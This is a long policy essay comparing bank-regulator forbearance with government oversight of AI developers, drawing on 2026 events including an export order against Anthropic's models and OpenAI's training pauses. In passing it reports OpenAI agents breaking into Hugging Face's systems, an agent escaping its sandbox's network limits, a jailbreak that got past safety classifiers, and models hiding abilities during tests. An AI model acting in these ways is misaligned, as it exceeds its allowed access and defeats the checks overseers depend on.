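There is a serious argument for waiting to regulate AI. *The Value of Waiting*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, applies the theory of real options to AI bills. A company may gain by waiting to see whether customers appear before it builds a factory, because it cannot easily reverse the investment. Legislators who hold off on a bill likewise keep the chance to write a better one. Winter and Bullock add that regulatory regimes are hard to change once they exist.

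But this is mainly an argument about permanent laws. Officials can lift a temporary halt, while a developer cannot recall a model after publishing its weights. *Technology Speed Limits* therefore applies the same reasoning in the opposite direction. If a technology is irreversible, holding back now preserves the option of stopping later. The better choice depends on which mistake is easier to undo and how quickly people learn. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) model a society that learns about a technology's risks over time and find that it should adopt the technology gradually. If the damage is proportional to productivity gains, faster growth means it should adopt the technology more slowly.

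Economists study a similar choice between waiting and acting early on climate change. According to *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), waiting can be best when people learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, whereas early action is better when learning is slow and a sudden tipping point may be near. AI changes quickly, but it is less clear how fast people learn about its dangers. Researchers learn a great deal from each new model, yet OpenAI took two months to understand what its own agents were doing.

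Now suppose a one-month test would show whether the model is dangerous. There is a 20 per cent chance that it is, and a dangerous model has a 10 per cent chance of causing the harm of 1,000 during the quarter, so the overall chance of harm is still 2 per cent. The harm is equally likely in each month, the cost of a halt is the same each month, and the official gets the same blame of 15 for any halt.

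| Choice | Expected cost to the public | Expected cost to the official |
|---|---|---|
| Halt for the whole quarter | 10 | 25 |
| Halt for one month during the test, and longer if the model is dangerous | 4.7 | 19.7 |
| Test while the model runs, then halt if it is dangerous | 8 | 7.7 |
| Never halt | 20 | 10 |

Testing the model while it runs is better for the public than halting it immediately for the whole quarter, which supports waiting to learn more. A short halt during the test is better still, because it avoids the first month's risk. The official prefers to test while the model runs, because they will be blamed only if the test goes badly, and that is when a halt is easiest to defend. Forbearance is therefore likely to mean asking for more evidence, then acting once the evidence is damning.

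Testing the model for a month while it runs works only if the test is informative. If the model can hide its abilities, the official learns nothing. Testing this way is also a poor choice if most of the harm would come early. If the whole risk falls in the first month, the public's loss is 20, the same as if the official never halted the model.

An official might also save a halt for a more dangerous model. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), an economic study of proposals to pace AI, draws on work by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which a later pause can be more valuable than an early one. If the public would tolerate only one long halt, using it too soon would be a mistake. But waiting would help only if officials could recognise the better moment and act on it.

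Winter and Bullock, who oppose strict regulation for now, think governments are not ready to impose it. Hiring experts, setting up secure testing and writing flexible legal powers take years, and they expect a government that starts only when the danger is unmistakable will probably be too late. An official who delays regulation without making these preparations gives up safety without gaining much ability to regulate later.

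### A developer close to a limit

An insolvent bank gambles because its owners have nothing left to lose. Leading AI developers generally do have something to lose, but a solvent company may still take too much risk if it could cause more harm than it can pay for. Suppose that skipping a safety test gains a developer 5 by letting it release a model sooner, but adds a 1 per cent chance of harm costing 1,000, which the developer would have to pay. A company worth 2,000 expects to lose 10, so it runs the test. A company worth 300 can lose only 300, so it expects to lose 3 and skips the test.

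Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it could not pay what a court might order. If a test had a 1% chance of causing harm worth 10,000, a company worth 2,000 would expect to lose only 20, because it cannot lose more than it is worth, and would still run the test if it expected to gain more than that. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports little evidence that the major AI developers are judgment-proof, and Anthropic's value of about $2.2 trillion in December 2026 supports that conclusion.

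This assumes that the courts make the company pay. If victims could prove their case only one time in five, the large company would expect to lose 2 from a harm of 1,000 and would skip the test too. So a rich developer may take too much risk, but its incentive to do so does not grow during a delay the way an insolvent bank's does. The bank comparison fits better if a developer's investors are about to abandon it, since a risky release might then be the owners' last chance to recover their money.

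A legal limit can cause a different problem. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, warns that if stricter rules apply once a model reaches a certain capability, companies may race to get there first or hide their progress. This would resemble Schilling's bank runs, in which depositors withdraw because they expect the regulator to step in. If an official hinted at a coming halt, a developer might release a model early. That risk may give the official another reason to stay quiet.

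### Where AI differs from banking

Mehta wants to adapt the post-2008 international bank rules to AI, but he notes that the comparison fails where it depends on a balance sheet, which AI capability lacks. When an examiner marks down a bank loan by 5, the bank's capital falls by 5, and anyone can check the arithmetic. No similar calculation links a model's test scores to the danger it poses. Officials could therefore delay action without crossing any clear line, and researchers could not show the delay by counting firms below a fixed ratio, as Hundtofte did with the thrifts. Mehta acknowledges the objection that bank-style measures for AI could give false assurance, because they would look rigorous without the conditions that make bank ratios useful.

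He also notes that no market continually reprices the risk a developer poses. Anthropic has since listed its shares, but their price reflects only the harm that shareholders expect to pay for, so shares in a company with a profitable but dangerous model might well rise.

AI also has no equivalent of the deposit insurance fund. When the FDIC closes a bank, it estimates the loss to the fund, and critics can ask how much smaller the loss would have been if the bank had been closed a year earlier. Harm from AI would fall on people in many places, and no agency would have to record it in its accounts. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* favours compulsory liability insurance, under which insurers would lose money if they underestimated the risk. An insurer that expected to pay for a disaster would have reason to complain about a slow regulator.

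An AI regulator would have no insurance fund, which also removes one cause of delay. The S&Ls' insurer left them open because it could not afford to close them. An AI regulator could order a halt without paying anyone, unless the government chose to help the developer's suppliers.

AI also changes faster than banking. Mehta puts AI cycles at weeks to quarters, compared with years for bank lending. INSEAD Knowledge contrasts the 30 days that finance allows for a response with the one day that AI might need. This overstates the difference, because 30 days is how long bank rules expect large banks to survive without outside help, and officials closed Silicon Valley Bank within two days of its run. But bank supervisors often had years of warning before a crisis. FINMA repeated some of its demands to Credit Suisse for years. If an AI supervisor did the same, the company would soon have replaced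 the models that the demands concerned.

A central bank can lend to a failing bank and stop a panic, sometimes within hours. Mehta points out that no one could do the equivalent after a misaligned AI system (one that pursues goals its makers did not intend) had spread. This makes a late halt much less useful than a late bank rescue. But central bank lending also makes forbearance possible. Official loans helped keep First Republic open for weeks while its managers looked for a buyer, and loans from the Swiss central bank kept Credit Suisse open for the few days before its sale. An AI official would have no comparable way to keep a dangerous system stable during a delay, and might feel more pressure to decide.

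Banks have rarely asked supervisors to slow them down, but AI developers have. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, the heads of the largest developers said publicly in September 2026 that AI was advancing too fast and that none of them could slow down alone. Thomas (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published a plan for federal oversight in June. In July Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, called for an industry-funded standards body supervised by the government.

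An official who halts a company that has asked for limits should face less blame. However, the companies want a limit that applies to everyone and fear a halt of one developer, because a company that stops alone loses its lead. In June, Anthropic published its plan for oversight and also objected to the order against its models. So these requests would make an official's job much easier if the halt covered the whole industry, but probably not if it covered one company. An industry-wide halt, unlike a halt of one company, would also leave customers with no other supplier.

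### Wills's case for supervisors

Wills thinks the uncertainty about AI is a reason to give officials more discretion. A detailed rule about today's models would soon be out of date, whereas supervisors can adjust their demands as they learn. They could also have new capabilities introduced to hospitals or power companies in stages, to give these institutions time to adapt. Governments already supervise nuclear power, aviation and medicine this way, and companies in those fields also know more than officials do.

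In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills argues that governments should use supervision only when no other kind of regulation can do the job, the goal is important enough to justify the risks of giving officials discretion, and supervision could achieve that goal. Wills believes that frontier AI meets all three conditions.

Information is the stronger half of the case. Supervisors who could read internal documents and interview staff might have learned about OpenAI's unexplained traffic before July, though they might have misunderstood it, as the engineers did. Discretion, the other half, allows officials to forbear. Wills's plan to hold back strict rules and tighten oversight later depends on officials tightening it, which blame and doubtful evidence would discourage. Wills also sees an advantage in letting cooperative companies expect lighter oversight. That would encourage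 candour, but it would also give officials who depended on a company's candour a reason not to upset it.

Wills concedes that companies may capture their supervisors, especially since the companies have more expertise and pay much higher salaries. Wills considers excessive deference a weak form of capture. Wills's remedies include moving supervisors between companies at least every five years, having other organisations review their work, and making them wait several years before a supervised company can hire them. Wills also hopes to recruit people who want to serve the public and to have real authority. A long wait would make industry salaries less tempting, but it might also discourage experts from joining the agency. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, who interviewed 17 experts on AI policy, report that the AI industry already has extensive influence over American debates about regulation.

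The small number of developers makes capture more likely. Washington Mutual supplied at least 12 per cent of its lenient regulator's revenue. If five developers paid equal fees to an industry-funded AI regulator, each would supply 20 per cent. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that companies pay into a common fund under an independent body, so that none paid its own examiners. This would protect examiners from pressure by a single company, but not from pressure by all five together.

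Mehta raises the opposite danger, that a government could use its supervisors to punish companies it disliked. Protecting supervisors from politicians would reduce this risk and might also make them more willing to halt a favoured company. But it would make mistaken halts harder to correct.

### Which explanations of delay carry over

The models of bank forbearance fit AI unevenly:

| Explanation of delay | Fit with AI | Main reason |
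|---|---|---|
| Officials leave before the losses appear (Kane) | Partial | Some harm could arrive within months, while the same officials are in office |
| Closure reveals poor monitoring (Boot and Thakor) | Good, if officials clear models | A withdrawal reverses their own decision |
| The threat is too expensive to carry out (Mailath and Mester) | Good | It needs only a costly halt |
| No healthy firm can take over (Acharya and Yorulmazer) | Good, if developers share a fault | Customers could not switch |
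| Too many weak firms to deal with (Martynova and colleagues) | Partial | There are few developers, but also few expert officials |
| Closure destroys trust in other firms (Morrison and White) | Poor | Customers have no reason to run |

Mailath and Mester's explanation fits best because it needs neither contagion nor a selfish official. Suppose a finished model is worth 12 to the economy, and safeguards would cost the developer 2 and remove an expected harm of 8. The official threatens to block any model without them. If the developer ignores the threat, blocking the model gives the public nothing and allowing it gives a net 4, so an official who cares only about the public allows it. The developer can foresee this, so it skips the safeguards to save 2, and the public gets 4 instead of 10.

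The threat is more credible if the official can delay the release until the developer adds the safeguards. If the delay reduces the public's benefit by 1, the public still gets 9, compared with 4 from an immediate release, so the official would order the delay. The developer gains nothing by adding the safeguards later and might as well include them from the start. Officials are therefore most likely to forbear if their only power is to ban a model outright, or if nobody knows how to make it safe.

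Acharya and Yorulmazer's explanation gives developers a reason to resemble each other. If all of them use similar methods and share a weakness, an official who finds it must halt every developer or none. A developer with an unusual weakness would be much easier to halt. Companies copy each other for many other reasons, so similar models would not prove that anyone sought this protection, though developers would still benefit from it.

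Staff shortages could matter even with only about five leading developers. The Institute for Security and Technology expects the proposed American review to have real force only if CAISI has enough people and tools to keep up with every release. If five developers each released a model every two months, CAISI would have 30 models to review a year. If it had enough staff for only 15, developers could expect half of their models to be released without a finished review. They would also know that releasing models close together made a thorough review of any one of them less likely.

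## What governments did about AI developers in 2026

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's newest models, and the company switched the models off for everyone. In July agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, and the federal government left OpenAI to decide when to stop training. The difference in treatment may only look like forbearance toward OpenAI. Forbearance requires a power to act, evidence that calls for using that power and a choice to wait, and few of the events of 2026 clearly involve all three.

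### Who could order a halt

No American agency had the job of deciding whether a frontier model was safe enough to train or release, so officials who wanted to stop a developer had to rely on laws written for other purposes. The European Union had a law aimed at general-purpose models but could not enforce it until August.

| Who | What they could order | Since | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Restriction, withdrawal or recall of a general-purpose model | 2 August 2026 | Covers only the EU market |
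| US Commerce Department | A licence requirement before foreigners get access | 2018 law, first used this way in June 2026 | Lawyers doubt that the law covers access to a model |
| European data-protection authorities | An end to a company's use of personal data | May 2018 | Does not concern what a model can do |
| Courts | An end to conduct that probably breaks the law | Long before AI | Somebody has to sue first |

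The EU's AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, but the Commission, the EU's executive, could not enforce them until August 2026. It can now demand documents, test models and require developers to reduce serious risks. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with revenue of $50 billion could be fined $1.5 billion. The Commission would normally start by asking for information, so it could go months without ordering a model's withdrawal and not be showing forbearance. Its powers are better suited to models already on sale than to those still in training.

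Data-protection authorities had already moved to halt specific uses of personal data. In March 2023 Italy's authority told OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks. In August 2024 Ireland's Data Protection Commission asked the High Court to stop the social network X from training its chatbot Grok on European users' posts. X agreed to suspend its use of posts collected since May and made that commitment permanent a month later. Because Grok stayed available, the Irish regulator faced little of the blame that might discourage an official from shutting down a popular service.

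In the United States, the officials who knew most about new models could not halt them. CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, tests models by agreement with their developers. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that lets the government vet the most advanced models for up to a month before release. *Cybersecurity executives urge the Trump administration to ease restrictions on Anthropic* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that developers' participation is voluntary. On 12 June the Commerce Secretary used export controls instead.

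### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, which finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive work. It released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking.

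On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. On the evening of 12 June Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model, and faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. The requirement would last "until further notice". Lutnick did not explain what the danger was.

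Formally, Americans could keep using both models. But the order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. According to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), a US official said that Amodei phoned Lutnick that night after realising the models would have to go offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal. If that is right, the department intended the licence requirement to force the withdrawal of a deployed model.

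It is unclear whether the department had this power. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains that the department had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology, or remote access to one as an export. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department said that people who use software over the internet without receiving its code are not receiving an export. A bill before Congress would give it authority over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it had none.

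Lutnick cited one provision that allows temporary controls on new technologies essential to national security, and another that allows a licence requirement if a product is too likely to reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department a factual basis for using the second provision, but says applying it to every foreigner in every country is unprecedented. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing partly that the department had exceeded its authority.

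### What the officials thought they knew

David Sacks, the White House adviser, gave the government's main public explanation on X. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Sacks said a trusted partner of both sides had found the jailbreak, officials had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and they had issued the order reluctantly after he refused. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had received no details and had never refused to fix anything (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

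Anthropic later examined Amazon's report. The researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic found that three other models could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight of the other models it tested on the exploit could reproduce it, including its own small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an interest in the result, but Amazon and the government had the same report and could have repeated them, so a false claim would have been risky.

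If Anthropic was right, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. Officials could still have worried that anyone who found a small gap in the safeguards might find a bigger one, and that Fable 5 had more dangerous abilities behind its safeguards than other models did. Nolan reports that an administration official told Axios that other models posed less risk because none exceeded Mythos's capability level. That would explain why the government ordered only Anthropic to act, although Fortune (2026) reports that Jassy had told Bessent he was concerned about every leading developer's models.

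Officials may have had another reason. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports a suspicion that an unnamed organisation with links to China had gained access to Mythos. Semafor could not establish where the White House got its information, and Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations. In a similar dispute some weeks earlier, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), officials had threatened export controls after learning that Anthropic had given Mythos to a foreign organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party. A source close to Anthropic said the organisation was a global telecoms company and that Anthropic had revoked its access without needing the threat.

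Anthropic also says that the government explicitly approved Fable 5 before its release. If so, officials reversed their own decision within days, the opposite of what Boot and Thakor's model predicts for a supervisor protecting its reputation. But these officials could blame Anthropic. One told Axios that the company had known a jailbreak could happen and had released the model anyway. That was true, but Anthropic had said publicly at launch that people would probably find jailbreaks.

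### How the order ended

Objections began within two days, when the security experts published their open letter. The signatories, from companies including Adobe and Nvidia, wrote that Anthropic's models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good at these tasks". They also asked for an open and scientific way of assessing AI risks.

Foreign politicians complained too. Former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. Al Carns, a British MP, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable 5. The model had been out for only three days, so they can have depended on it only slightly, but the loss of access worried governments for reasons beyond this one model. The order also undermined the administration's programme to sell American AI abroad. Dean Ball,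 a former Trump adviser, told Axios that the government's readiness to cut off foreign customers made the programme's strategy irrelevant (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026).

Anthropic also had reasons to settle. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, notes that it relied on federal contracts and was preparing to go public. Investors would worry that the government could switch off Anthropic's models at any time. Anthropic complied with the order while disputing it, and sent engineers to Washington. Its co-founder Tom Brown went through the models' behaviour with government specialists. The US official who spoke to Axios said CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) judged Anthropic's first changes inadequate and asked for more.

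On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Brown that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 (Ozkan, 2026, *US lifts block on Anthropic Mythos 5 AI model*). More than 100 companies and institutions regained access (CNA, *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to some US companies*), and Anthropic's foreign employees could use the model again. Fable 5 remained unavailable until 1 July, the day after the department lifted the controls on both models.

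By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time, though it also interrupted harmless coding requests more often. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* that Anthropic also agreed with the government to look for security risks and address them, help write standards for future models, report malicious activity and give federal testers earlier access to its most advanced models.

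The two accounts of the testing are hard to reconcile, and each suits the people who gave it. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The US official claims that CAISI found the company's early fixes inadequate. CAISI may have thought the safeguards were strong in general and still wanted the one gap closed.

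Lutnick never published the condition that Anthropic had to meet, so outsiders cannot tell from the announcement whether Anthropic had met it when the order ended. If the condition was that Amazon's technique must stop working, Anthropic had more or less met it. If it was that nobody should be able to jailbreak the model, Anthropic had not met it and says that probably no developer could. Ending the order would then be forbearance, because the department stopped using its power while the condition for using it still held.

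Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that, while the order was in force, the government asked OpenAI to restrict its new model, GPT-5.6, to partners that officials had vetted. OpenAI complied without an order, though it said that such oversight "should not become the long-term default" (NDTV Profit, 2026). Officials had just shown that they would carry out a threat. In Martynova and colleagues' model, banks similarly raise capital voluntarily when they believe the supervisor will otherwise step in.

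### OpenAI's agents and OpenAI's pauses

The intrusion at Hugging Face in July did more visible harm than Amazon's jailbreak. OpenAI's agents had entered another company's live systems, whereas nobody had publicly shown that Fable 5 helped anyone commit a crime. Yet the federal response consisted largely of investigations. Axios reported that Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the breach in September. On 30 September an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating several leading AI companies. The FTC's investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach.

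Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI* describes a later incident of unauthorised access to an Australian portal for health-insurance statistics. In September an agent in training got around the network restrictions on its sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI then paused "all training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" of its most capable models, its second pause in less than three months. Inference means running a model, and tool use, which OpenAI said it was defining broadly, means letting a model operate other software. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

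The government's export powers did not fit these events well. Commerce had used them in June to keep foreigners away from a model, but at OpenAI the danger came from agents under the company's control. A licence requirement would have let American staff continue the same work. It could have disrupted the company by shutting out foreign employees, as one did at Anthropic, but Lutnick would have had to stretch a law about foreign military intelligence even further to cover an escaped agent.

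The European Commission could not have ordered anything in July, because its enforcement powers began on 2 August. After that it could demand information, but its power to withdraw a model from the market would not have clearly applied to agents that OpenAI had not yet sold.

OpenAI's pauses made a government order less urgent, but they also left the company to decide when the danger had passed. Washington Mutual's supervisor relied on its managers' promises in much the same way, although OpenAI, unlike those managers, gave up something by stopping. If OpenAI said it was ready to resume and officials disagreed, they would need the power to stop it, and it is not clear that they have it.

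### Florida's request to a court

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, did try to halt model development at OpenAI. He sued the company and Altman on 1 June, after investigators read the ChatGPT conversations of a man accused of killing two people at Florida State University in 2025. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT was responsible. On 28 September Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues. WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) lists his requests, which include making OpenAI stop developing any model without independent safeguards and approval, stop offering ChatGPT to children in Florida and stop prompting users to prolong conversations.

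Uthmeier used OpenAI's own warnings as evidence. Altman had called for the industry to slow down and told the UN Security Council that OpenAI should not train models unless it could make an extremely strong case that people could control them. Paul Christiano, a new member of OpenAI's board, had written that there was a meaningful risk of catastrophic loss of control in the near future. In the motion, quoted in Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development*, Uthmeier calls it "a rare request for an injunction where the Defendants themselves have publicly endorsed it".

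OpenAI said it wanted to work with Florida and other states on rules for the whole industry, "not just one company". Uthmeier invited Altman to join the request, which was a way to test how much OpenAI would accept.

Even if Uthmeier wins, the order might not achieve much. The state law he relied on allows injunctions that are "effective throughout the state", so Tom's Hardware doubts that the order would apply elsewhere. If OpenAI trains its models outside Florida, stopping training only inside the state would change almost nothing. The company could also argue that it had already paused. Uthmeier's request would still require someone outside OpenAI to approve its safeguards before it resumed.

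FOX 13's *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development* reported that the judge had yet to decide. Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*, a Wall Street Journal article from October, mentions the request but no ruling. Taking weeks over such a request is not forbearance, because a court has to hear both sides before it can know whether the conditions for an injunction are met.

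Uthmeier's incentives differed greatly from a bank supervisor's. He was campaigning for election that autumn, according to CBS News' *Judge declines to immediately halt Hope Florida ads*, and the Wall Street Journal describes growing public anxiety about AI. Suing a large technology company could win him votes. A halt would cost Florida little directly, because OpenAI's staff and most of its investors are elsewhere. An official in that position may ask for a halt too readily. His motives do not weaken the evidence in his motion, but they make his case a poor test of whether officials in general would hesitate.

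### Forbearance, missing powers, politics or a proportionate response

| Event | Did officials have the power? | Did the condition for using it appear to be met? | Did they choose to wait? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | They claimed it, on a new reading of export law | Disputed | No, they acted within about a day of Amazon's warning |
| GPT-5.6, June | The same claimed power | Unknown | No, they asked for a limited release |
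| Hugging Face intrusion, July | Doubtful in the US, and not yet in the EU | No clear condition existed | Unclear |
| OpenAI's September incidents | A court could act on request | For the judge to decide | Florida asked for an order; federal officials did not |

A lack of legal powers explains the response to OpenAI better than forbearance does. No federal official had clear authority to stop a training run, and there was no published condition for stopping one that the intrusion could have met. The June order weakens this explanation, because Lutnick had no clear authority over remote access to a model either, and he acted anyway. The government found a legal basis for that halt in a day, and it might have found a basis for another if it had wanted to. Nobody outside the administration knows whether officials looked for one in July.

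Politics may explain why the administration acted so quickly in June. The Defense Department had already quarrelled with Anthropic after the company refused to let the department use its models for "all lawful purposes". An administration official told Axios that "everybody" had called Anthropic a bad actor, and that the officials who had wanted to give it a chance were now having doubts. Relations worsened after the order, when the company enlisted a cybersecurity expert whom the administration saw as a "radical Democrat". One person who knew the administration's thinking said that a change of attitude might be enough if perfect safeguards were impossible, which is a strange thing to say about a serious threat to national security.

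Other evidence suggests that the order was not purely political. The warning came from Amazon, which had invested in Anthropic and stood to lose from its troubles. White House officials had been repairing relations with Anthropic after the Pentagon dispute, and they denied that the two matters were connected. Two weeks later, they also asked OpenAI to limit its new model. If the government had wanted only to punish Anthropic, it would have had little reason to lift the order after 18 days, although by then it had won concessions.

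The order was proportionate in that it covered two new models but not the older ones, and it ended after Anthropic closed the gap. But it was too broad in barring users in allied countries and Anthropic's own researchers along with possible spies, and Lutnick gave no reasons for it. Officials could have ordered Anthropic to block only the type of request that Amazon had used and left the rest of Fable 5 available. They say they first spent hours asking the company to cooperate, and Anthropic says it never refused, so it is hard to know whether a narrower order would have worked. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress warned that the order might discourage developers from being open with the government, which would make later dangers harder to find.

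The speed of the June order is evidence that officials will not always be too frightened to halt a leading developer. But this kind of halt should be the easiest for an official to order. Customers could use an older Anthropic model or a rival's, the fault looked repairable, and the officials distrusted the company. Lutnick could also hold the model back until Anthropic improved it, instead of banning it permanently. Officials have not yet had to decide what to do about a fault that a developer could not fix, or about a model that customers had relied on for years.

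A single halt is limited evidence of a government's willingness to act against AI developers. Suppose a reluctant government would halt a developer in 30 per cent of the cases that called for it, a firm government would do so in 80 per cent, and an observer initially thinks the two equally likely. After one halt, the observer should put the chance that the government is reluctant at about 27 per cent. But if even a reluctant government would halt a company it distrusted 80 per cent of the time, as often as a firm one, halting such a company should leave the chance at 50 per cent. Even the comparison of strict and lenient bank examiners, which covered thousands of banks, left the saving per failure uncertain.

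Any such count would leave out cases in which officials quietly decided not to act. Much of the evidence of forbearance toward banks came from emails, examination records and inquiries that became available years later. The equivalent records for 2026 would include the results of the tests CAISI and the NSA ran on Fable 5, and any messages Commerce officials sent each other about OpenAI in July.

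The customer's lawsuit might have settled whether Commerce can treat access to a model as an export. But the order it challenged is no longer in effect, so a court may well dismiss the case as moot. If so, it will remain unclear whether the next Commerce Secretary has this power. The Secretary could cite June 2026 as a precedent for halting a developer, or the opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 as grounds for waiting.

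## Rules that force a supervisor to act, in banking and for AI

Supervisors who are free to delay action often do, and bankers know this. One remedy is a trigger, a condition fixed in advance that obliges or permits a supervisor to act. Congress wrote triggers into American banking law in 1991, after the savings and loan crisis, and researchers, legislators and AI developers have since proposed similar rules for AI. How well these rules work depends on whether anyone can measure the trigger, whether the firm can manipulate it, who may waive it, and whether customers keep essential services during a halt.

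### Prompt corrective action

In *Bank Supervision* (1991), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, reviewed how regulators had handled 72 cases and concluded that they could and should have acted more strongly in 37. GAO asked for tripwires tied to specific unsafe practices. Congress later passed a law that tied them mainly to capital instead, in a rule called prompt corrective action.

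The U.S. Code sorts insured banks into five categories and leaves regulators to set most of the levels. They use several ratios, of which the simplest is the leverage ratio, capital as a share of total assets. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) gives the levels in force after the financial crisis:

| Category | Leverage ratio | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 5% or more | No special restrictions |
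| Adequately capitalised | 4% or more | The FDIC can restrict deposits that the bank raises through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Below 4% | The bank must submit a plan to restore its capital, generally within 45 days, and needs approval to grow, open branches or start new businesses |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 3% | The regulator must take at least one stronger step, such as making the bank sell shares, merge or dismiss managers |
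| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% or less | The regulator must generally close the bank within 90 days |

Tangible equity is the owners' stake without intangible items such as goodwill. A bank that misses the minimum on any one ratio is undercapitalised. Regulators have since tightened the top category. A well-capitalised bank now has to meet four ratios instead of three, although the leverage minimum is still 5 per cent, according to the current Federal Reserve rule as reproduced by BankersOnline.

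The 90-day rule lets the regulator do something other than close the bank if the FDIC agrees and the regulator documents why this would better protect the insurance fund. That decision lapses after another 90 days unless the regulator makes a new one. If the bank is still critically undercapitalised on average during the quarter that begins 270 days after it became so, the regulator must appoint a receiver.

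Even then, the bank can stay open if it has positive net worth, is following an approved plan, is profitable or improving, and is reducing its share of bad loans. The heads of both agencies must also certify that it is viable and that they do not expect it to fail. A regulator can therefore keep such a bank open for about a year before the two agency heads have to make that certification.

The rule had its first severe test after 2007. Between January 2006 and September 2010, 569 banks fell into the three lowest categories. By the end of that period, 270 had failed and 223 were still undercapitalised or on the FDIC's list of problem banks. Another 46 had merged or dissolved at little or no cost to the insurance fund, and 30 had recovered.

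All 270 failures cost the fund money. The median loss was 27.7 per cent of a bank's assets, compared with 29.1 per cent for the 25 banks that failed without first falling into the three lowest categories. After GAO controlled for differences in the banks' condition, losses were 1 to 3 percentage points lower for banks that had gone through the process, a difference that could be due to chance.

That comparison leaves out some of the rule's benefits. Banks often hold extra capital to stay above its thresholds, and nobody can count the failures this prevented. FDIC officials told GAO that the 90-day notice gives buyers time to inspect a bank, which raises their bids. They also said the rule helps state regulators close banks despite heavy pressure to forbear.

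The rule's main weakness was that it was triggered by falling capital, which drops only after loans go bad and earnings fall. Nearly half of the banks that failed did so after two or fewer quarters below the capital threshold. A review by the Federal Reserve's inspector general (Federal Reserve OIG, 2011) concluded that regulators had applied the rule appropriately, but that its reliance on capital and the sudden downturn had limited its effect.

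Regulators had often seen trouble earlier. More than 80 per cent of the failed banks had been on a watch list, for more than a year on average, yet in many cases regulators took no enforcement action or acted only in the last days before failure. So supervisors had to act where the rule applied, but elsewhere they used their discretion much as before. Congress had also told them in 1991 to set standards for management, pay and asset quality, but they made little use of that power. In 2011 GAO again recommended triggers based on unsafe practices.

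### Two banks that stayed above the line

IndyMac, a California thrift with about $32 billion in assets, shows how a supervisor can avoid a trigger without waiving it. In May 2008 its parent company gave it $18 million, and the Office of Thrift Supervision let it record the money as if it had arrived by 31 March. The sum was less than a tenth of 1 per cent of the thrift's assets, but it kept one of its capital ratios at the 10 per cent needed to count as well capitalised.

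Without the backdating, IndyMac would have needed the FDIC's permission to keep taking the brokered deposits it relied on. The bank failed that July and cost the insurance fund more than $10 billion. The Treasury's inspector general disclosed the backdating in December. Darrel Dochow, the official who had approved it, had helped take the Lincoln Savings case away from the San Francisco regulators two decades earlier.

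Silicon Valley Bank avoided the trigger without anyone having to falsify a date. The trigger depended on the leverage ratio, which anyone could calculate. The bank's ratio was about 8 per cent at the end of 2022, comfortably above the 5 per cent line, because the rules let it leave out bond losses that would otherwise have put it in the lowest category.

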